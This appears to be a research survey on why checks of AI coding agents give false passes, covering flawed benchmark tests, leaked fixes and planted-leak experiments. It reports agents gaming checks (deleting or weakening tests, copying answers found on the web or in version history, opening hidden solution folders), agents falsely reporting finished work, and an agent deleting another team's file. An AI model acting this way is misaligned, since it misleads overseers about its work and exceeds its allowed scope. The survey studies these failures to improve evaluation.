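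To test whether the model had made mistakes simply because it was a poor judge, Park and Choi gave it a task in which success was visible in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same model made no false acceptances on this task. The loop that trusted the agent's own report still accepted useless changes half the time, because it never checked the requirements.

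The model could therefore apply a known standard, but on the original task it had no way to predict how the simulated visitors would respond. Ji and Ding found something similar when they asked language models which of two proposed code changes had improved a score more. At the start of a run, the models were right in 82.8% of the cases where they gave a consistent answer. After three or more accepted changes, they were right in only 56.9% of such cases, although they gave consistent answers no less often. When the models were also given a short list of similar earlier attempts and whether each had worked, their accuracy late in a run rose to 83.5%.

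The sign-up experiment is a pilot, with one main task, one agent model and three runs per verifier. The definition of a false acceptance also changed after the plan was registered. The original definition covered only changes with exactly zero effect. Under it, none of the three verifiers made any false acceptances on this task, because every change they accepted that didn't help made things worse. Including harmful changes makes sense, but the first hypothesis was confirmed only under the new definition.

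The size of the effects also depends on the simulator. For example, testimonials have no benefit in it, so adding one can only make the page longer and heavier. Park and Choi reply that real websites behave similarly, and cite published experiments in which around two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. Those experiments support the general pattern but not the specific effect sizes.

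The simulator is also an imperfect proxy. It counts sign-ups, so removing the email confirmation step raises the score. In one run, the stronger model rejected that change because it would let in unverified accounts. The experiment counted this as a false rejection, though many website owners would make the same decision.

The idea for the experiment came from a real web service where an agent loop had judged its own progress for about six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. A single case without a comparison can't show that the self-assessment caused the stagnation.

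### An archive whose results held up

Hu and Tang cite two 2026 audits of other self-improving systems as documenting fragile or unreplicated gains. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* studies variance, task order and underspecification. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* examines loops that improve the software around a model. The resulting agents didn't consistently beat the simpler approach of using the same budget for more computation on each task.

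A re-examination of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, gave a more reassuring result. The system tests each new version on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and stores it in an archive, from which it picks versions to develop further. The published archive contains 245 versions and 6,006 evaluations, each recording whether one version's code passed the tests for one task.

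In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked whether unreliable tests could have changed the system's main results. They took 1,929 of the evaluations, covering the versions that mattered most for those results. For each evaluation, they applied the saved code and ran the tests six times, three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core to imitate an overloaded machine.

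Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed results under normal conditions, and both involved the same task. They were also the only ones whose majority result changed on the slower machine. The best version still ranked first, with 100 of 200 tasks solved against 87 for the runner-up. Unstable tests could have cut its lead from 13 tasks to 12 at most. The ranking of the system's three variants didn't change either. The full system's best version had solved 50% of its tasks, compared with 39% for a variant without self-improvement and 23% for one without open-ended exploration.

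Another 23 evaluations gave the same result in all six runs but disagreed with the archive. Seven of these disagreements came from a revised list of required tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated machines couldn't do. The last seven had no clear explanation and didn't recur when the researchers repeated the experiment on a second machine. None of these differences changed the main results, but that was partly luck. Seven changed verdicts could have let the variant without self-improvement catch up with the full system, but none of the 23 involved that variant, and those affecting the top two versions of the full system cancelled out.

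This experiment reran the checks on code that the agents had already written, without having the agents solve the tasks again. It also preserved the history of the search, so every version kept its original parent, and it left the scores of all other evaluations unchanged. It therefore measured only one source of random error, the instability of the tests, which was tiny compared with the differences in question.

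That result doesn't rule out large errors elsewhere. The check in Hu and Tang's loops only compared the model's answer with the correct one, so rerunning it on the saved answers would have produced the same verdicts every time. The loops with 16 items still overstated their accuracy by 13 to 20 points, mainly because of which items happened to be in the selection set. The sign-up simulator was just as repeatable, and an agent that couldn't consult it still made the page worse.

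The margins also differed. One changed verdict moves a score by 0.5 points on 200 tasks and by 6.25 points on 16. A lead of 13 tasks is safe if repeated runs rarely change a verdict, but many decisions in a loop depend on much smaller leads.

Even the 13-task lead is less secure against other kinds of chance. The paired standard error of the difference between two such agents' scores is probably about 3.5 points, so the winner's 6.5-point lead is slightly less than two standard errors. The winner also had the highest score of the eight versions that attempted the full set of tasks, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated. Both agents would have to attempt a new set of tasks to show whether it would win again.

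The re-execution also did not test the system's intermediate decisions. According to the published code, a new version first attempted ten tasks and had to solve at least four before moving on to more. With so few tasks, one wrong verdict could end a promising line of development or let a poor one continue. Ding and colleagues couldn't reconstruct these decisions, because 38 of the 89 modified versions kept in the archive had solved fewer tasks than the rule required.

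## Tests and objectives that leave out part of what was wanted

Ding and colleagues almost always got the same verdict when they reran the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, but a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes such an error in scores for τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests by changing records in a database. The scorer makes the correct changes itself and compares the resulting database with the agent's, but then leaves the correct version in place of the agent's. Chen's software requested a second score after each conversation had ended, so the scorer compared the correct database with itself.

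Over 4,320 conversations, the measured success rate was 94.3%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%, and a different agent came out on top. Ten times as many conversations would have reduced the standard error but not the 29-point mistake. (τ-bench's own software uses the first score, which this fault doesn't affect.)

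Chen's error came from a bug in how two programs interacted. More often, a check has a fixed gap because someone wrote it for one purpose and an optimiser then uses it as the full definition of the task.

### Loose, narrow and wide tests

A *loose* test suite doesn't check everything the task requires, so incorrect work can pass. A *narrow* test accepts only one of several correct implementations, and a *wide* test checks for something the task never requested. Narrow and wide tests both add requirements that aren't part of the task, so correct work can fail. The same test suite can be loose in one place and narrow or wide in another.

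Real examples are easy to find in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Both take their tests from the developers' original change and hide them from the agent.

One SWE-Bench Pro task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people with an invitation register without an email address, but both of its tests still supply one. A patch that keeps the email compulsory could therefore pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes this example from a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. The post's author suspects that the benchmark collected any change that touched a test file, and that the change behind these tests only adapted old ones to a new function signature.

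OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a narrow test. One task, from the code checker pylint, is to add type hints to the diagrams that one of its tools draws. The developers' solution included a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error.

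The same audit describes a wide test in the mathematics library SymPy. The function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p but, according to the task description, misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original change fixed this bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

When a test checks only part of the wanted behaviour, an optimisation loop accepts a patch that implements only that part, and completing the patch doesn't raise the score. A later edit can also break the untested behaviour without lowering the score.

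When a narrow test rejects a correct solution, an agent that can read the import error will rename its function, which is harmless but improves nothing, but an agent that learns only that it failed may discard the solution and try a worse one. With a wide test, an agent that sees the failures will add features nobody requested, and the loop will accept the larger patch as the better one.

A test can also be wrong. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, once had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". According to the LessWrong post, SWE-Bench Pro copied tests from that period, so they pass only if the program reports that 3 is one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. A greedy loop that started from a correct version would replace it with a broken one and record an improvement.

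### Program repair and plausible patches

Researchers in automatic program repair had to deal with tests that incorrect programs could pass long before language models could write useful code. Their tools took a program with a failing test and tried edits until every test passed, which produced what the field calls a *plausible* patch. *ComPass* (2026) defines a plausible patch as *correct* if it is equivalent to the fix the developer intended, and as *overfitting* otherwise.

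*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports that Qi and colleagues examined three early repair techniques in 2015 and found overfitting rates of 92% to 98%. It also cites work by Smith and colleagues from the same year on patches that fail held-out tests, and it attributes overfitting to the incomplete tests that guided the search. A small set of tests rules out very few programs, so a search through many small edits will often find one that passes the tests before it finds the real fix.

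Agents built on language models also read the bug description, and they overfit much less. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches from three such systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark counted 7.8% of the patches as correct even though they failed the developers' test suite.

The study also generated new tests to compare each plausible patch with the developers' fix, and found differences in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, since the task may not specify that behaviour. Manual inspection found that 28.6% of the patches that behaved differently were certainly wrong. If the inspected patches were typical, at least 8% of all plausible patches were wrong.

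### OpenAI's two audits

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Of the 138, 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other faults.

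OpenAI audited only problems that o3 kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set. The audit also misses most loose tests, because they make problems easier to pass and o3 would tend to pass those problems too consistently for them to be selected.

If no agent could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Narrow tests can therefore favour a model that has seen the original solution over one that is better at programming.

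OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

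Some of the faults were tiny. In one OpenLibrary task, the description specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all 144 were broken, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the lower count, or 105 of the 249 in the higher one. Loose tests can explain some of these passes. Others may come from lucky guesses, memory or cheating. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history.

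The two reviews disagreed most about loose tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the review by agents named them in 4.1%. Loose tests are probably the hardest fault to notice, because a bad patch that passes looks like any other success. When a narrow test rejects a good patch, the failure gives someone a reason to investigate.

For the second audit, OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second change locates the fault in the description instead of the test, and either view is reasonable. The SymPy tests were right for the original change, which fixed three bugs, and became wide only when the benchmark paired them with a description of just one of those bugs.

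### Building to the test

The agents in the benchmarks above never see the verdict while they work. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied what changes when agents can see it. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, using the web framework Angular instead of React.

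The agent had the original's complete source code, so there was no doubt about how the table should behave. The instructions were to produce a library, meaning code that other developers can import into their own applications. They specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out a single large demo.

A hidden suite of 222 tests operated the table in a browser and checked that it behaved like the original. A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. A correct library with a working demo would pass all 222 tests.

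Each model did the task nine times. In three runs it had no access to the tests. In another three it could run them at any time but could see only their names and whether each one passed, and the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last three, the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance.

After each run, Ma and colleagues examined four parts of the library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating with the keyboard. They called a part dead if the library contained it but the demo used its own copy of the code, and missing if the library had no working version.

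| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts dead or missing, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | With the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| | Without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

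Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They checked their work with small tests of individual functions, which didn't cover what happens when a user clicks or drags something. An agent considered testing in a browser in only one of the six runs, and decided against it.

Eleven of the twelve runs with access to the tests used them, and all eleven scored 221 or 222. Seven of those eleven produced libraries with at least one dead or missing part, for a total of 12 dead parts and 8 missing ones. The twelfth run, by GPT-5.5, never ran the tests and produced an intact library that scored 161, much like the runs without access.

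To confirm that the dead parts were unused, the researchers replaced the main functions in those parts with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, they disabled the library's column resizing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to an intact Claude library made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The worst case was a GPT-5.5 run that scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The agent's final message still listed "standalone table primitives" among what it had delivered. In another run, the agent wrote early on that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

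Other work that the tests didn't measure also disappeared. All three Claude runs without access included a package file for publishing the library and 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests. None of the six Claude runs with access included either, even when the library was intact. (The missing package files partly reflect a different choice of build tools.)

Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the tests contained no false targets and the agents couldn't read the tests' source code. The table in the demo worked, but no test checked whether the demo used the library, and the agents that ran the tests often didn't meet that requirement.

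Access to the tests didn't always do damage. In the three Claude runs with the warning, the agent passed every test and delivered an intact library, a better result than any run without access. The warning may have helped, but GPT-5.5 ignored it in both runs where it used the tests, and three runs per condition are too few to separate a real effect from luck. The experiment also covers only one task and one agent product, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how common it is.

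### Passes reached by luck

A passing verdict also doesn't show how the agent arrived at its patch. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They scored each remaining run on how much of the map it covered and on whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. They called a run a "Lucky Pass" if it scored below 47 out of 100.

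By this measure, 122 runs (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. In the two largest groups, the agent reached a passing patch by trial and error (42 runs) or made a partial fix that passed because of gaps in the tests (41 runs). In another 19, the agent made a quick edit and never checked it. Fifteen were valid solutions reached by an unusual route, so the label "lucky" does not fit them.

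Only the 41 partial fixes are direct evidence of loose tests, and they make up 3.6% of the passing runs. That number is uncertain because a program assigned the labels by comparing each run with the map, without testing the patches further, so some fixes labeled partial may be complete.

One task, from the Python library Requests, accounts for 16 of the 122. In one of its passing runs, the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug, then stopped without editing the library's source code. If the log is complete, the unrepaired code passed tests that are supposed to fail on it. That would mean the task or its environment is faulty, and every pass on that task would be doubtful.

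A patch found by trial and error can be correct, but each attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to pass a loose test. Suppose that 5% of an agent's wrong patches would pass the tests. If the agent keeps submitting different wrong patches until one passes, the chance of a false acceptance within 20 attempts is 64%.

### Qualities that nobody tests

A program can pass all its tests and still become slower, more expensive or harder to maintain. For example, the FrontierRefactor runs described earlier passed every functional test but slowed the program down. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in the software that surrounds a coding agent's model. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, twice each on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The language model stayed the same throughout,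 so any lasting change had to come from the surrounding software.

Two releases stood out for how many tokens they used:

| Release | Tokens per task, before and after | Change | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1.5 | 216,600 to 329,900 | +52% | 26% to 26% |
| 0.3.0 | 259,000 to 599,600 | +131% | 26% to 33% |

The paper's discussion gives these increases as 139% and 182%, but its measurements for the same releases give the smaller figures in the table. Both releases had passed all of the project's automated checks. None of the project's more than 300 tests measured token use or how well the agent solved coding tasks.

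Release 0.1.5 is a clear regression on this benchmark because it cost 50% more and solved no more tasks. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the results of tool calls reach the model. Release 0.3.0 is harder to judge. Its 7-point gain in tasks solved is only about twice the standard error implied by the variation between repeated runs, so it may be noise. Even if the gain is real, the cost per solved task rose by about 80%. Some users would accept that increase and others wouldn't, and the project had no stated limit for deciding whether it was acceptable.

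Over all 35 releases, token use rose significantly, while the share of tasks solved showed no significant trend. The first prompt grew by about 8% and the number of exchanges with the model by 18%. These increases compound because the agent resends the whole conversation at every exchange.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues think the project probably doesn't test for this because of the cost. Qwen Code's developers merged about 20 changes a day, so running 50 tasks twice for each change would take about 2,000 agent runs daily.

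### What more tests can fix

Writing more tests works when the gap is known. Once a good test covers the gap, it stays closed, whereas random errors come back on every run. Many of the gaps described here would have been easy to close. A single test that registers a NodeBB user without an email address would reject the patches that still require one, and a limit on tokens would have flagged both Qwen Code releases.

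But the number of tests matters less than what they can detect. Another thousand browser tests like the 222 in *Building to the Test* would have passed the same demos, because a browser can't show whether a button's code belongs to the library. Someone had to think of checking that before they could write a test for it. People often discover a requirement only when they see it violated. The owner of a sign-up page may not think to write "keep the email confirmation" until an agent removes it.

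Adding examples also can't make a specification complete. Tests are basically pairs of inputs and outputs, and *Obstacles in Fully Automatic Program Repair* (2020) cites the argument that such pairs can't fully specify the intended behaviour. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Each test also needs a correct answer to compare with, and working out that answer is known as the *oracle problem*.

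A program that already behaves correctly can supply those answers, and the same survey describes a repair method that uses one in place of a test suite. This helps when someone is translating or speeding up old code, but a new feature has no earlier version to compare with. Even a perfect reference covers only part of what people want. The agents rebuilding the Fluent UI table had such a reference, which showed how the table should behave but not how the new code should be organised.

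Adding tests can also cause more correct solutions to be rejected. Developers usually write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests tend to depend on details of how that change works. SWE-Bench Pro includes a list of requirements with each task, which was meant to make such tests fair. According to the LessWrong post, those lists often include details that no test checks, so a solution can pass without meeting every requirement. Before relying on a new test, its author should check that it fails on a wrong solution and passes on a correct one that somebody else wrote differently.

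## When agents find and exploit errors in the check

A check that wrongly passes one bad solution in a hundred does little harm when a person writes one solution and runs the check once. An agent that keeps trying until something passes is more likely to get a bad solution through the same check, and a larger share of its passes are false on harder tasks.

Suppose each attempt at a task has a probability p of solving it properly and a probability q of slipping through a gap in the check. Then

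share of passing attempts that are false = q / (p + q)

On an easy task, with p at 50% and q at 1%, 2% of passes are false. On a hard task, with p at 0.5% and q still at 1%, 67% are false, even though the check is no worse. If a loop makes up to 100 attempts at the hard task and stops at the first pass, it has a 26% chance of ending with a real solution and a 52% chance of ending with a false one.

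So far the agent hits the gap only by chance. But most loops show the agent its earlier successes, whether as the incumbent's code, a log of what worked or the parent of the next program. An agent that can work out why an attempt passed can take the same route again. If 50 other tasks have the same gap, a false acceptance that once took 100 attempts can happen on the first attempt at each of them. (Training a model on the same verdicts can make the route a habit.)

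Exploitable errors in checks are common. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, in which the prompt encouraged models to look for exploits. The models found exploits in 331 of the tasks (18%). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), which appears to describe the same trials, reports exploits in 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The models couldn't read the verifiers' source code. Some tasks had several independent exploits, so fixing one did not remove the others.

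### Exploits and honest mistakes

Most reported exploits fall into four classes, and each resembles something a good programmer might do.

| Exploit | What the agent does | Legitimate work that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening the tests | Deletes, skips or loosens a check that its work fails | Updating a test after the requirements change |
| Special-casing visible inputs | Returns the expected answers for inputs it has seen, without computing them | Handling a real edge case separately |
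| Retrieving the answer | Copies an existing solution or the expected outputs | Reading documentation or reusing a permitted library |
| Altering the measurement | Changes the timer, the scorer or the data they read | Repairing a real fault in a benchmark |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows (METR, 2026). An honest mistake involves neither, but it can still cause a false acceptance, as when an agent fixes half of a bug and passes because nobody wrote a test for the other half. To pass the next task wrongly, the agent would have to make a new mistake, whereas it can repeat an exploit at will.

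Some cases are harder to classify. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a session in which a user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests. The agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to pass, then reported the tests as converted. Deleting an obsolete test can be the right decision, so the agent's clearest fault was the false report.

### Planting a leak and logging who opens it

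Measuring how often agents exploit a check without encouragement requires recognising exploits in long records of commands, a job researchers often give to a language model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that such a judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests added little. In ambiguous cases, the judge has to infer what the agent was trying to do, and its errors affect the measured rate.

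Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plant the exploit themselves, so they don't need a judge. They added a folder called `admin` to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, containing the reference solution and the hidden tests, as if left there by accident. A monitor logs every read or write to those files, and the verifier collects the log when the agent finishes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had introduced the method on text-based games.

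The log doesn't depend on how the agent describes its actions or on how anyone interprets them. Every task offers the same exploit, so a model can't look better just because its tasks had fewer gaps. The main drawback is that the monitor misses every exploit the researchers didn't plant, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound.

The rates could also be too high, because the log records whether an agent opened a file but not whether it used the contents. An agent that searches every file for a word would open the planted files too. A solution left beside the task is easier to find than most real leaks, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

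Roth and colleagues ran five models on every task with five different prompts. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid" a possible vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
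| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The second column is probably the most realistic, because a designer can always tell an agent not to cheat but can't name an exploit that nobody has discovered yet. With that general warning, four of the models still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs, and Gemini did so in 60%.

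Under the same prompt, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. This fits the formula above, since shortcuts make up more of the passes when real solutions are rare. But half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so the agents weren't mainly opening the files as a last resort. They may have noticed the folder when they first listed the directory.

Roth and colleagues also ran the four models other than Gemini on two older benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated the most on the planted leaks and the least on ImpossibleBench, so a model's cheating rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

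### Fixes copied from the web

The developers' original fixes for SWE-Bench Pro tasks are often public, so agents can find the answers without anyone having planted them. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit at Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. A language model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without seeing which ones had passed, and classified whether the agent had retrieved the known answer.

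In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which extended past the date of the bug. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

Cursor then sealed the environment by hiding the history and blocking most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

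If 63% of the passes used a retrieved fix, those passes account for about 55 of the original 87 points. The score fell by only 14 points when retrieval became difficult, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself but had copied the answer anyway. This estimate assumes that sealing the environment didn't lower the score in other ways, but it may also have blocked some legitimate uses of the web.

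The benchmark's broken tasks probably explain part of the fall. An agent may need to see the original fix to pass a narrow test, so a lower score on those tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse at programming than it appeared.

The audit also gives some evidence that agents find more shortcuts when they search more. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's score by 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and by 8 to 9 at its two highest. For GPT-5.5, the drop grew from 1.1 points at medium effort to 3.4 at the highest setting. Differences of a point or two could be noise, but both models' scores fell most at their highest effort settings.

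Agents may search for a leaked answer even when there is none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer couldn't leak, and nearly every model still tried to recover it. The attempts escalated from searching the project's history to searching its underlying storage, and then the whole file system, for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They were concentrated on the hardest problems, and models differed in how often and how far they escalated. These attempts couldn't produce a false acceptance, but they show what the same agents would probably do in an environment with a leak.

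### How often agents cheat now

Cheating can be common enough to make a capability score unusable. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, the answer depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
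|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, although its summary gives no percentage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an earlier METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

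Rates are also high in cybersecurity tests, where finding ways around barriers is part of the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking challenges and audited every run. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cyber tasks cheated and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

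Serious misconduct is much rarer in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, using language-model judges that they had checked and refined by hand. They looked for agents that oversold their success or weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission. They counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

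In SWE-chat, a public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe evasion of monitoring. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. The often-quoted rate of about 2% applies only to the public collection, and the rate across all sessions is about 1% for each behaviour. The study doesn't establish why the two groups differ. Overselling isn't always reward hacking, because many of these sessions had no automatic score to raise. It becomes an exploit when a loop accepts changes on the agent's word, as one version of the sign-up-page experiment did.

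In early December 2026, several outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of benchmarks from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that each variant runs five times.

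InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra with the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was at 8.0%.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as well as fooling a verifier. In one run, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. There are also so few scenarios that a model that cheats every time in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for the difference between 4% and 60%.

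A model that rarely exploits errors in a test may do so more often in ordinary work if it can recognise the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task with a planted shortcut that Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same statement lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

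The result is tentative, as peralice acknowledges, because it covers one environment and a few days' work. But on peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, though Gray Swan gave both models 4.1%. At first, peralice thought the automatic grader had flagged some of Fable's runs by mistake, but then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

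The newest models from some companies seem to cheat less on tests designed to detect it. It is unclear whether greater capability itself leads to more cheating. Rogero's review cites one benchmark on which more capable models cheated less overall and two on which they generally cheated more, though one company's models were an exception on each of those two.

### A prompt that satisfied a lenient judge

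Most of the exploits above relied on a flaw in the check that was present on every run. An optimiser can also exploit a check whose verdicts vary. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the optimiser GEPA as it rewrote the prompt of an agent that performs tasks on a GitLab code-hosting website. A language model judged whether the agent had succeeded.

Researchers used earlier runs to pick out fixable tasks, which a better prompt could reliably fix, and flaky tasks, which succeeded about half the time with any prompt. Flaky tasks usually behaved this way because the judge gave different verdicts on nearly identical results. When GEPA trained on 16 fixable tasks mixed with easy ones, it came close to solving all 16. When the same 16 were mixed with flaky tasks instead, it never solved more than 12 of them.

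In the tenth round of the flaky mixture, the optimiser added an instruction for tasks that didn't name a clear target. The agent was to "perform a plausible generic action to fulfill the mechanical requirement of the task" rather than ask for clarification. One task was to clone a repository. The agent looked up the command, never ran it, and reported that it had cloned the repository. The judge accepted this because the agent had no terminal to run the command in.

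An inconsistent judge's errors average out only if they don't depend on what the agent writes. Suppose a judge passes an honest "I couldn't do this" 5% of the time and a plausible false claim 50% of the time. Each verdict is still unpredictable, but an optimiser that switches from the first answer to the second raises the pass rate by 45 percentage points without the agent gaining any new ability. Repeating the measurement would show the same gain, because the optimiser has turned part of the noise into a bias that it controls.

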